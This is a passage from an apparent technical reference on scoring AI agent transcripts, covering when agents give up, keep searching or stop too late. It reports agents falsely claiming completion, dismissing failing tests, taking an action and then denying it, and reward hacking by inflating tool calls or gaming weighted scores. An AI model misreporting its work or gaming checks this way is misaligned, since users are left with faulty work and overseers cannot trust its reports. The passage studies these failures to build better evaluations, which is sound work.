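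Letting agents ask questions can also lead them to give up. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took tasks that at least two of three models had solved and damaged the instructions, for instance by removing a detail or adding a false assumption. Seven models attempted the damaged tasks, with and without the option to question a simulated user who knew the original request. On operating-system and database tasks, being able to ask raised every model's success rate for every type of damage.

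On tasks that used outside services, it often did the opposite. When the researchers made the wording ambiguous, success fell by 25 percentage points on average. Three models account for 93% of that drop: Llama 4 fell from 68% to 6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 64% to 5%, and Qwen3 from 75% to 32%. The other four changed by between −11 and +2 points, although Bao and colleagues describe the drop on service tasks as universal.

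They give two reasons besides the longer context. Some agents began writing malformed tool calls once they could also write questions. Others mistook a technical error from a service for a sign that the request was unclear, and gave up when they could have recovered without help. The success rates combine these failures, so the drop doesn't measure how often agents quit. But the same models solved most of these tasks when they didn't have the option to ask, so they must have been able to succeed in many of the runs they failed.

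### Searching on when the source has failed

Agents also make the opposite mistake. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents general-knowledge questions that each required two facts, a small set of paragraphs to search, and a budget of eight actions. The search tool worked normally in one condition. In the other five, the researchers made it return paragraphs from unrelated questions, either throughout, for only the first one, two or three results, or from the third result onward. An agent would therefore do badly if it always stopped using the tool at the first bad result, or if it never stopped.

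When asked separately whether each result was useful, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching anyway. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, whereas it answered only one when left to itself.

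For the smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimated both sides of the stopping calculation. Answering after the fifth useless result succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, and continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time. Searching on was therefore a mistake even if searches cost nothing. (The instructions didn't mention the budget or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so the agents had some excuse.)

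Stopping here means giving up on the search tool and answering from memory, rather than abandoning the task. The two decisions have the same structure, though, and the study tested several ways to improve the first. The table gives average success over the six conditions.

| What changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
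| Agent told it may answer from memory | 21.3% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 51.7% |
| Same, with the budget stated | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Same permission, with a stopping rule stated | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Harness enforces the stopping rule | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |

The rule was to answer after five useless results in a row. Permission to answer from memory barely affected Llama and Qwen2.5. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but regardless of the evidence. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before getting any real results.

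Stating the budget in the prompt, and warning that unanswered questions counted as wrong, raised success for all four models. By success rate alone, this worked about as well as enforcing the rule. But when a tool was failing, the three smaller models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last permitted action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models waited until the sixteenth and made about twice as many calls with no more success. They were timing their answers by the stated budget and still weren't using the tool's results to decide when to stop.

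To measure whether stopping follows the evidence, the researchers compared decisions made at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful)

An agent that decides when to stop only by how long it has run has Δ = 0, because both histories are equally long. One that gives up as useless results accumulate has a positive Δ. The four models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 without help, between −0.20 and 0 with the budget stated, and between +0.33 and +0.37 with the rule enforced. A negative score can be reasonable, since an agent that has already found something useful has more reason to answer. In a separate statistical model that allowed for this, each additional useless result still made the smaller agents very slightly less likely to stop.

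Larger models did somewhat better. Only Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence in deciding when to stop without help, and even it used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. The threshold of five suits this experiment because any tool that recovered did so after at most three failures. With a real search service that might recover after six failures, the same rule would sometimes make the agent quit too early.

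### Acting when the task should stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure both errors in one benchmark. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments such as email, banking and travel booking. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. In the other, a single change means it should refuse or ask a question. The change might be a missing detail, a broken tool, or two contradictory records.

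An agent passes a pair only by handling both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts fails the second task in every pair, and one that always refuses fails the first, so neither passes any pair. An agent that ignores the content and acts on each task with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 passed the most pairs, at 59.5% and 59.4%. On average, the 17 models were right on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for stopping. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the action tasks and 65.4% of the stopping tasks, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus was the only model better at stopping than at acting. A benchmark made up only of solvable tasks would have ranked Gemini well ahead of Opus.

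For the average model, passing the first task of a pair was weakly associated with failing the second (a correlation of −0.10). As in the search study, agents often didn't act on evidence they had. When the reason to stop emerged only during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information.

The results also show why an agent that rightly stops has to tell the user. In 17.8% of runs on the tasks that called for stopping, the agent held back from the harmful action or final answer but never explained that it was refusing or needed something. Liu, Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because the user doesn't know what happened. In another 2.6%, the agent took the action or delivered the result and then claimed it hadn't.

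An agent can also be right to stop but do so too late. On one travel task, seven models cancelled the user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. They should have stopped one step earlier, before cancelling the flight.

These scores measure persistence only indirectly. In 166 of the 263 pairs, the agent could find the reason to stop in the instructions or the list of tools, so it had to decide whether to begin at all. The pairs with a failing tool come closer to testing when an agent gives up, and models passed about 56% of them on average, from 25% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 76% for GPT-5.5. Some failures on the solvable tasks probably reflect a lack of skill, because models did worse on those that required changing something in the environment, which often took several tool calls.

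### Pairs that share an obstacle

The solvable task in each *AGENTABSTAIN* pair contains no deliberate obstacle. An agent that gives up at the first error could therefore pass both tasks, stopping when the tool breaks and finishing when nothing goes wrong. A test of persistence needs two tasks that begin with the same failure, which the agent can overcome in only one of them.

For example, the agent may need data from a service that doesn't respond. In the solvable version, the service has crashed and the agent has permission to restart it. In the unsolvable version, the owner has permanently shut it down. Both versions produce the same error message, but the service's log gives the cause. The table shows what three invented agents might score on 100 such pairs.

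| Agent | Solvable tasks completed | Unsolvable tasks stopped correctly | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stops | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops at the first error | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Reads the log, then decides | 60 | 80 | 48 |

The figure of 48 is calculated by treating success on the two tasks of a pair as independent. The agent that never stops looks best if only the solvable tasks are scored, and the agent that stops at the first error looks best if only the unsolvable ones are. The agent that finds out whether a task is solvable looks best only when the tasks are scored in pairs.

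The search experiment already has part of this design, because a tool that recovers after three failures at first returns the same kind of useless results as one that never recovers. But the agent can only find out which tool it has by searching again. A log that it can read in one step makes a cleaner test, because an agent that ignores the log has no good reason either to continue or to stop. If the agent has no way to tell the two versions apart, it can only guess, and the pair measures its general willingness to keep going.

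## False claims of completion

An agent that stops with the work unfinished can admit it or report that the task is done. The grader's verdict is enough to show that a report of success is false, but only the transcript can show whether the agent relied on an inadequate test or saw the failure and dismissed it.

### Four claims about one line of code

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to take 10% off every order of $100 or more. The agent attempts the task in four separate runs and ends each one with "done". One run gets it right. In the other three, the agent writes a condition that applies only above $100, so an order of exactly $100 gets no discount and the grader fails the work.

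| What the agent did before the report | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Wrote the right condition and tested it at $99, $100 and $101 | True claim |
| Wrote the wrong condition and tested it only at $50 and $150 | Honest mistake after a weak check |
| Wrote the wrong condition and ran nothing | Claim made without any check |
| Wrote the wrong condition, saw a test fail at $100 and blamed rounding | Claim contradicted by the transcript |

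The last three runs contain the same code and the same final message. To tell them apart, a scorer has to find the last check the agent ran, see what it covered, and look for contrary results the agent left unresolved. A test that failed early and passed after a repair doesn't count against the agent's claim of completion.

The check also has to come after the last edit. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build and improve other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol claimed that its final program produced the required reports in both of its test cases. The transcript contains plenty of tests, but the file the model delivered differed from every version it had run.

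A true claim can be as poorly supported as a false one. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, the Trae harness did almost no checking but usually solved the task, so most of its reports of success would have been true but almost unsupported. A scorer should therefore record the support for true claims as well as false ones. Otherwise the scorer will notice a habit of not checking only on tasks the agent gets wrong.

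### How informative a claim is

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on the same code. For example, an agent might build an interpreter for one version of a programming language and then upgrade it release by release. The paper calls each request a step, but this report calls it a stage to avoid confusion with an agent's single actions. Each stage had a time limit of two to four hours and its own hidden tests.

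Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports without being told which model had written them or whether the work had passed. In 52% of failed stages, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In 26%, it named a specific failing check or missing feature and stopped anyway. In another 3%, it gave the time limit as a reason for stopping, and the remaining 19% ended without a final report.

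Agents also reported 73% of passed stages as complete without naming a shortcoming. Out of 100 stages, about 65 fail and 35 pass, so we should expect about 34 false claims of completion and 26 true ones. The claims would be false 57% of the time, compared with a failure rate of 65% for all stages, so an agent's report of success gives little extra reason to trust its work.

The models differed a good deal. Stages that Opus 5.5 reported as complete failed 26% of the time, against 43% of all its stages. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%. Opus's claims were more informative partly because it named a gap in 68% of its failed stages, while no model outside the Claude family did so in more than 37%. (Opus was labelling some of its own reports, and may have recognised the style.)

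Some of the claims may be true as worded. In the optimization stages, an agent passes only if its code is faster than a reference solution, and 88.2% of the failures there gave correct output but were too slow. An agent that failed this way could have truthfully reported that it made the code faster without changing the output. Optimization makes up about a fifth of all stages, so this probably explains only a minority of the 52%. A scorer should still compare the wording of a claim with what the grader required.

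Kumar and colleagues also recorded how their desktop agent and the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B reported on the same 361 tasks.

| | Stronger agent | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
| Completion claims | 331 | 214 |
| Share of claims that were correct | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Failed runs that ended in a claim | 64 of 71 (90%) | 118 of 248 (48%) |

The share of an agent's success claims that are correct depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds, so it can make a stronger agent's claims look more informative than they are. The stronger agent claimed success after nearly every run, and a claim raised the chance that the task was solved only from 80.3% to 80.7%. A claim from the weaker agent raised it from 31.3% to 44.9%.

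Of the other seven failed runs, six ran out of steps and one was stopped by a content filter, so every failed run that the stronger agent ended itself finished with a claim of success. Seven of the 71 failures were on impossible tasks that a preliminary check had let through, and the agent claimed success on all seven. It had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

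Kumar and colleagues report that the weaker agent declared failure 142 times, and conclude that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble. Their figures give reason to doubt this. The weaker agent claimed completion in 214 runs and made no such claim in the other 147, and 147 of its runs also reached the 100-step limit. If these are mostly the same runs, the 142 admissions may be how the harness recorded running out of steps. In any case, two agents with different harnesses are weak evidence for a trend.

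The stronger agent's claims of success were correct 88% of the time within ten steps and 41% of the time after fifty. The drop could be due to harder tasks producing longer runs, rather than the agent becoming less candid during a long run. If the agent claims success whenever it stops, the share of correct claims is its success rate on runs of that length.

### Tests that share the agent's misreading

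An agent that misunderstands a request will usually write a test with the same misunderstanding. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, Qwen 3.8 Max was building an email server and reversed the order of the arguments in a command that moves messages, to match a test it had written. The official specification, which gave the right order, was in its workspace.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on such tests. Ten agents extended software features through 73 chains of requests, without receiving hidden test results between stages. The paper classifies why each agent stopped: after a successful check, without verification, after dismissing a failure, after ignoring a failure, or without having done any work. Combined with the hidden test results, these categories roughly match the four kinds of claim. Three language models assigned the categories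 by majority vote. A researcher labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' labels and agreed with them on 165 of the stop reasons.

The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Of these, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of those that ended on a failing test. The gap was similar when comparing agents on the same stage (52.9% against 47.9%), so differences in difficulty don't explain why it is so small.

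The tests may still have been useful. Suppose agents attempt 100 stages and misread the request in 40. They read the other 60 correctly but make coding errors in 20 of them. Their tests catch 18 of these errors, which the agents fix, but none of the misreadings. All 100 stages now end on a passing test, and 58 are right, up from 40 without testing. Since every stage ends on a pass, a reader can't use the final pass to identify the 58 that are right.

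Checking more of the requirements helps somewhat. When the agent's checks exercised every stated requirement, its code passed the hidden tests in 54.9% of stages, compared with 42.1% when they exercised only some. But a test can exercise a requirement and still expect the wrong result. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 60 stages where the checks covered every requirement and the agent's tests passed, but the hidden tests failed. Vague instructions don't excuse most of these errors, because the specifications explicitly stated the first expectation that the agent's code violated in 34 stages and implied it in 12 more. In the remaining 14, the expectation followed from the original code.

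Successful agents often had something independent to check their work against. On a task to build software for encrypted connections, a passing run by Opus 5.5 built an established set of conformance tests from packages available in its environment and fixed the bugs they exposed. A failing run by Gemini 4 Argon tested only whether its program worked with one existing implementation. To judge whether a check was weak, a scorer should ask where the expected answers came from, because a hundred tests that an agent wrote from its own reading may be weaker support than one comparison with a program known to be correct.

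### Failures explained away

In 367 of the FeatureArc stages, the agent's last test failed, and in 321 of those the agent attributed the failure to an unrelated or older problem. The agents could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but they did so in only 23 cases.

An unsupported dismissal can still be right. The agent dismissed the failure in 321 of the 367 stages and did not in the other 46. About 166 stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, so at least 120 of the dismissals came in stages where the new behaviour worked. FeatureArc therefore codes separately whether a test on the starting code supports the dismissal, nobody checked it, or the transcript contradicts it. The human labeller agreed with the models on 41 of 44 such judgements.

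Even a supported dismissal needs care in a long project, because the code at the start of each stage already contains the agent's earlier work. A test that fails at that point may be failing because of the agent's own earlier mistake. Inherited defects contributed to 72.9% of failures after the first stage, and in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. An agent can therefore do the latest work correctly, report it as done and still fail because of a mistake it made hours before.

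In examples from Zeng and colleagues, the contrary evidence was more direct. While extending a library for 3D scan data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" where the documentation called for 0. It accepted the result because the previous release's code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. While Claude Fable 5.1 was modernising a Python program, its own type checker flagged 11 methods, which the model judged acceptable.

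In one of Kumar and colleagues' failed runs, the agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and later reported that it was done. This counts as a contradicted claim unless something between the two statements justified the change. A scorer has to read the steps in between before assigning the label, because agents often announce that something is impossible shortly before finding a way to do it.

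### Plans and edits mistaken for results

An agent may also treat finishing its plan as finishing the task. In a document-editing task that Kumar and colleagues examined, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style, and the result would have scored 0.29. Given the right content, the same agent scored 0.99 in 32 steps. Its behaviour looked the same in both runs, so a scorer who only compared the work with the plan would have passed both.

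Agents can make the same mistake with a single edit. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to refresh the page and search again to see all the serious findings. The page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect. The agent had inferred the edit's effect without looking at the page.

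In another case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". But it had put them on a new branch in the main repository, and the request was about a branch in a contributor's own copy. A grader that only ran tests could easily have accepted this work. The study classed 235 claims (69.3%) as overstating success, and in 110 of these the agent overstated how much of the request it had completed.

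Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports a more extreme case that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described to Fortune. A user asked Anthropic's Claude Code to go through 80 files one by one, flag problems and fix what it could. It reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but the user found that it had opened only 11.

This is a second-hand account of an unnamed user's experience, and others can't examine the transcript. Agents can read many files with one script, so counting individual file openings could undercount the files read. If the count is right, the transcript contradicts the agent's claim, but the account doesn't show why. The agent may have copied its list of planned work into the report, lost track of what it had read, or done something else.

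*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a controlled study, suggests that false claims of completion are common. Agents had to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file entirely unread. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a complete review that its own context contradicted or didn't mention the gap. Runs with such overclaims were also more likely to miss planted defects than runs in which the agent read at least part of every file.

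OpenAI's *codex system card*, a safety document published with its coding agent Codex in May 2025, lists falsely claiming to have completed a task as a separate risk. OpenAI acknowledged that this sometimes happened on extremely difficult or impossible programming tasks, including one that asked Codex to modify code that didn't exist.

The card's mitigations are safety training and letting the user inspect what the agent did, including its changes to the code. Inspecting the changes would help with the request to modify missing code, because the user would find none. It would help much less with the 80 files, because a file that the agent read and found sound would be unchanged, just like a file it never opened. Only the record of the agent's actions can show which files it read.

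OpenAI (2025) also says the model behind Codex was trained to run tests repeatedly until they pass. This should improve the code, but it also encourages the model to stop once the tests pass, whether or not they reflect what the user asked for.

### Training that rewards an answer

Training can raise the number of answers that look finished much faster than the number that are correct. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter web agent with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Singh and colleagues used. The tasks required several facts from different pages, such as the submission deadlines for each part of a conference. The table converts the study's percentages, from runs allowed 16 rounds of interaction, into counts out of its 150 test questions.

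| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No usable answer | 74 | 6 |
| Answer with an error or omission | 43 | 94 |
| Fully correct answer | 33 | 50 |

With training, the agent's completion rate, which the study defines as how often it gives a final answer that the grading software can read, rose from 50.7% to 96.0%. Full correctness rose only from 22.0% to 33.3%. The agent got 17 more questions right, but its answers became less reliable, as the fully correct share of the answers it gave fell from 43% to 35%.

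Larger budgets widened the gap between answers given and answers fully right in some cases. One version of the agent, trained only on questions that people had verified, went from 8 rounds to 16 with four times as much context. It gave 28 more answers but got three fewer fully right. The drop of three could easily be chance, but the extra answers clearly did not bring a matching gain in correctness.

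An agent can complete an answer without quite claiming success. Some readable answers contained "not found" in place of a fact, which is a kind of admission that the agent failed to find it. An answer that lists two of seven requested items without comment is closer to a false claim, because the reader will assume the list is complete.

The reward gave credit for correctness, a readable answer and productive tool use. One run answered after six rounds and scored 0.8 despite receiving nothing for correctness. Ending without an answer would have brought a penalty, so in a run like this, guessing scored higher than giving up. The study suggests giving credit for format and process only when the evidence supports the answer. The reward could also give credit for accurately stating what is missing, since otherwise the agent's best alternative to a wrong answer may be to give no answer.

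### Why a false claim doesn't establish deception

If training rewards confident final answers, a model can learn to produce them without representing anyone as deceived. A false claim of completion therefore doesn't show by itself that an agent meant to mislead. To deceive, the agent must have noticed that the work was unfinished and reported otherwise to influence what the user believed. A claim made after a weak test gives no sign that the agent noticed, and it may not have noticed even when the transcript contradicts its claim.

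One reason is that the transcript may contain evidence that is no longer in the model's context. Harnesses often drop older material to save space, and Kumar and colleagues' agent could see only its five most recent screenshots. A scorer with the full transcript might find proof of failure that the model could not see when it wrote its report. The overclaiming study handles this better by comparing claims with the agent's context.

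Models can also fail to use evidence they have. The agents Zhang and colleagues tested could recognise useless search results almost perfectly when asked, but still kept searching. Similarly, a model might call a test result a failure in one sentence and write a conventional success message in the next.

Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, but this is only weak reassurance because they didn't study agents with an incentive to evade monitoring. Stronger evidence of intent would be reasoning in which the agent notes that the work is unfinished and decides to hide it. Researchers could also vary whether the agent expects anyone to check its work. If its reports were accurate only when it expected a check, the false ones would be hard to explain as honest mistakes, although the agent might simply work more carefully then.

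A false report does the same harm to a user who relies on it, regardless of why it is false. The scorer can record the false claim and the available evidence without determining the agent's motive.

### Separating the claim from the decision to stop

Suppose two agents stop working after seeing the discount test fail at $100. Their code is the same, and they would have the same chance of success if they continued. One reports that orders of exactly $100 still get no discount, while the other reports that everything works. The agents were equally persistent, but the first agent's user knows what remains to be fixed, and the second agent's user may deploy the faulty code.

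A single label for how a run ended will lose one of these facts. METR counted both kinds of run as premature abandonment, which hides the false report. PushBench's definition has the opposite weakness, because it classes an early end as a premature stop only if the agent makes no claim of completion. An agent could lower its rate of premature stops on PushBench just by claiming success each time it gave up. The two judgements should be separate entries:

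| | Agent says the work is unfinished | Agent says the work is done |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing was worthwhile | Premature quitting | Premature quitting and a false claim |
| Continuing was not worthwhile | Justified stop | False claim |

In the upper-right case, a scorer should also note whether the agent had any sign that the work was incomplete. An agent that honestly but mistakenly believed it had finished did stop too soon, and it needs better checks. But its stopping is little evidence of how it responds to an obstacle it knows about.

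The entry for the claim also needs a value for no report. Nearly a fifth of the failed stages in Multi-step SWE ended without a final report, and an agent that never reported anything would never make a false claim. An agent could also avoid false claims by attaching the same vague warning to every report. Zeng and colleagues guard against this by asking for a specific failing check or missing feature. But their label doesn't establish that the named problem caused the grader to reject the work, and an agent that admits a cosmetic fault but misses a serious one has told the user very little.

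Agents' admissions of failure seem to deserve more trust than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, the record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, though with so few reports the true error rate for such admissions could still be as high as 13%. If the pattern holds, people who deploy agents could save most of their checking for runs that are reported as complete.

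## Scoring a whole transcript

No single measure covers a whole run. Loop rules don't detect false claims, verified progress doesn't count useful diagnosis, and estimating the prefix value takes hundreds of extra continuations. The procedure below combines these measures into one record. Most of its parts come from published studies, but the combination is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

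The scorer first writes down the goal, the budget, the harness and anything the agent is not allowed to do, then splits the run into attempts and names the subgoal that each one serves. Every retry gets four entries:

- New information: whether the agent learned something relevant that the transcript did not already contain. A failure counts if it ruled out an explanation that was still open, unless a quick check would have done the same.
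- Changed assumption: whether the retry dropped an assumption that earlier failures gave reason to suspect.
- Verified progress: whether the amount of work the grader would confirm rose, fell or stayed the same.
- Permitted means: whether the agent kept within its permissions.

Agents sometimes get past an obstacle by exceeding their permissions, and the scorer records such retries apart and gives them no credit.

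A permitted retry is productive if it brought new information or raised verified progress. Empty retries and loops are defined as before. A retry that changed an assumption but did neither falls between productive and empty. It earns no credit, because an agent can keep changing its approach without learning anything. A long series of such retries suggests strategy churn.

The main figure for the run is then

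productive share = (steps in productive attempts after the first failure) / (all steps after the first failure while the goal is unmet)

The scorer judges retries and first attempts at other parts of the goal by the same test, and excludes well-timed checks on a running job from both counts. If nothing failed, the share is undefined and the scorer should enter "not applicable". *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats its recovery scores this way, so an agent that never strayed from the path doesn't get a perfect score for recovering.

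Last comes the ending:

- The agent solved the task.
- It stopped with the task unsolved and said so, which is either a justified stop or premature quitting.
- It claimed completion with the task unsolved. The scorer also notes what the agent had checked, and whether continuing was worthwhile.
- It exhausted its budget.

Runs that crash, or that end without a report for some other reason, need an entry of their own.

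### Three runs of one task

Suppose an agent has 40 steps to load twelve monthly sales files into a database. The grader, which the agent can't see, compares each month's total with the company's accounts. Two changes in the files make the task harder. The decimal mark becomes a comma in March. Receipt numbers restart at 1 in September, when the shop gets new tills, and the database rejects any receipt number it already holds.

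Three runs begin with the same eight steps. The agent writes an import script that loads January and February correctly but stops at March with the message "invalid number". Each run then has 32 steps left.

The first run is varied and unlucky. The table gives its four retries, all of which used permitted means.

| Steps | What the agent did | New information | Changed assumption | Months confirmed |
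|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–14 | Found the decimal commas and changed the number format | Yes | Yes | 2 → 8 |
| 15–22 | Removed repeated lines from the September file, but the database still rejected it | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| 23–26 | Sent the same rows in smaller batches | No | No | 8 |
| 27–40 | Found that receipt numbers restart in September and began building a table that also uses the date | Yes | Yes | 8 |

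Repeated lines were a sensible first guess at why the database received the same receipt number twice, but they were not the cause. The budget ran out before the new table was ready.

In the second run, the agent spends four steps printing the March file, which shows the commas, and rerunning the script unchanged. It then retries seven more times, taking four steps each time. It reinstalls the database library, renames columns and changes the batch size, but always assumes that the numbers contain a decimal point. The error stays the same until the budget runs out.

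The agent in the third run takes eight steps to find and fix the commas. When the database rejects September, the agent spends six steps on a setting that makes the database silently skip any row it would reject. The script now finishes without an error, but it loads no sales from September onward. The agent uses the other 18 steps to tidy its code, write instructions and rerun the script, and reports at step 40 that all twelve months are loaded.

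| | Varied and unlucky | Looping | Falsely complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | No | No | No |
| Steps | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Retries | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Months confirmed | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Retries in a loop | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Productive share | 28/32 (88%) | 4/32 (13%) | 8/32 (25%) |
| Ending | Budget exhausted | Budget exhausted | Claimed complete, against an unresolved rejection |

All three runs have the same success rate and length. Counting retries makes the looping agent look the most persistent. Verified progress distinguishes the looping run from the other two, but it is eight months for both the first and third runs. The productive share is needed to separate those two, and the ending is needed to show that the third agent misinformed its user.

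The productive share depends on judgement. A strict reader might say that the agent should have compared receipt numbers between months, a quick check, before removing repeated lines. Without credit for those eight steps, the first run's share falls to 20/32, or 63%, which is still far above the other two. A difference of ten points between two runs would mean much less, because a single disputed retry could reverse it.

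The share is also coarse because it counts every step of a productive attempt. An agent that found the cause in one step and then wasted thirteen would score as well as the first agent did in its last attempt. Dividing the transcript into shorter attempts reduces this problem but gives readers more boundaries to disagree about.

Averaging over many runs also requires choosing between the mean of each run's share and the share of all steps pooled together. Suppose one run has 2 productive steps out of 4 after its first failure and another has 10 out of 96. The mean of the two shares is 30%, but the pooled share is 12%, because the long run contributes 96 of the 100 steps. The mean better describes a typical run, and the pooled share better describes how the computing was used.

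*How GUI Agents Fail* averages recovery length over successful recoveries only, so an agent that recovers only from easy mistakes will seem to recover quickly. Its main average for looping also covers only runs that contain a loop, so it doesn't show how often loops happen. Both averages should be reported with the number of cases they cover.

### How agents could game a weighted score

It is tempting to reduce the record to one number. Suppose a benchmark scores each run as

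S = 0.5p + 0.3v + 0.2b

where p is the share of the work that the grader confirms, v is the share of retries whose commands differ from all earlier ones, and b is the share of the budget the agent used. The terms are meant to capture progress, flexibility and effort. The table applies the score to the three runs and to some variations. In the honest stop, only the database's owner may change the table, so the agent loads eight months, finds the clash of receipt numbers, and reports it at step 20.

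| Run | p | v | b | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and unlucky | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Falsely complete | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Looping, as above | 0.17 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Looping, with one command repeated | 0.17 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Honest stop at step 20 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| The same, followed by 20 idle steps | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

Rewording its commands raises the looping agent's score by 0.26 but brings it no closer to the goal. The agent that was right to stop would score 0.10 higher if it wasted the rest of its budget.

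Agents can learn to exploit such loopholes during training. *ASTRA* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, tested a reward based only on the share of subtasks solved. The agents made more and more tool calls until training collapsed. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes agents that inspect images by cropping them. When they received a bonus for using tools, the number of calls rose rapidly while their reasoning grew more repetitive. Their reasoning also grew repetitive without the bonus, so the bonus wasn't the only cause.

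More careful definitions of novelty also have problems. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses several rewards meant to make an agent explore, using an alarm whose display shows random digits. A reward for surprising observations encourages the agent to keep the display running, even after it has learned that the digits are random and can learn nothing more from them. Another reward is 1/√n for an observation seen n times. A scorer that applied this to transcripts would give the full bonus to every error message with a new file name.

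An obvious fix is to drop v and b and use the productive share q, for example as S = 0.5p + 0.5q. The first run then scores 0.77, the falsely complete run 0.46 and the looping run 0.15, which is a sensible order. Rewording no longer raises the score, and idling lowers it. But if the first agent had used its last step to announce that all twelve months were loaded, it would still score 0.77.

Adding a term for honesty doesn't fully solve this. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that a weighted average can always hide a failure on a critical measure. If that measure has weight w < 1, a system that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else averages 1 − w. This is higher than the average of a system that scores b on every measure, where 0 < b < 1 − w, even though the second system is better on the critical measure. If honesty has a weight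 of 0.3, an agent that always misreports its work can score 0.7 and beat an agent that scores 0.6 on every measure.

The proof shows that such a pair exists for any weights, so the average alone cannot certify that an agent is honest or stays within its permissions. It does not show that real agents often form such a pair.

Some evaluators therefore cap the total. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores into a weighted total out of 100, but limits the total to 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less. A small change in one of these three scores can then cause a large jump in the total. If the ten weights were equal and the other nine scores perfect, raising security from 29.9 to 30 would lift the total from 30 to 93.

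*Willful Disobedience* (2026) avoids the cliff by capping the weighted average at the lowest critical score. The falsely complete run would then get 0 if honesty were critical. But agents with the same lowest critical score may get the same total even if their other scores differ widely.

A profile keeps all of this visible by reporting the entries side by side. An agent can still game one entry, such as by reading files that look relevant to collect new information. But the gain wouldn't cancel a false claim in another entry, and a reader would see the high productive share alongside the lack of progress.

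Entries in a profile can mislead when read alone. One of the twelve reliability metrics in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on the same task. If the agent's success rate on a task is p, the metric is (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores a perfect 1 and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The productive share has a similar weakness, because an agent could respond well to every failure and never finish a task.

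### The best case for one number

*AgentAudit* defends its total score by arguing that ten separate scores are hard to compare across many agents. Anyone choosing between two agents has to weigh the scores somehow, and a published formula at least lets others criticize the weights. A reader who has only the separate scores may weigh them differently for each agent without noticing.

Training supplies a stronger reason, because methods such as GRPO need one number per attempt. *ASTRA* shows that a well-chosen number can balance opposite errors. Rewarding only the subtasks solved per tool call made the agents use their tools far less, the reverse of what happened with the share of subtasks solved. The researchers then combined the two. If an agent solves s of n subtasks with c tool calls, its reward is, apart from a tiny constant,

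F1 = 2s / (n + c)

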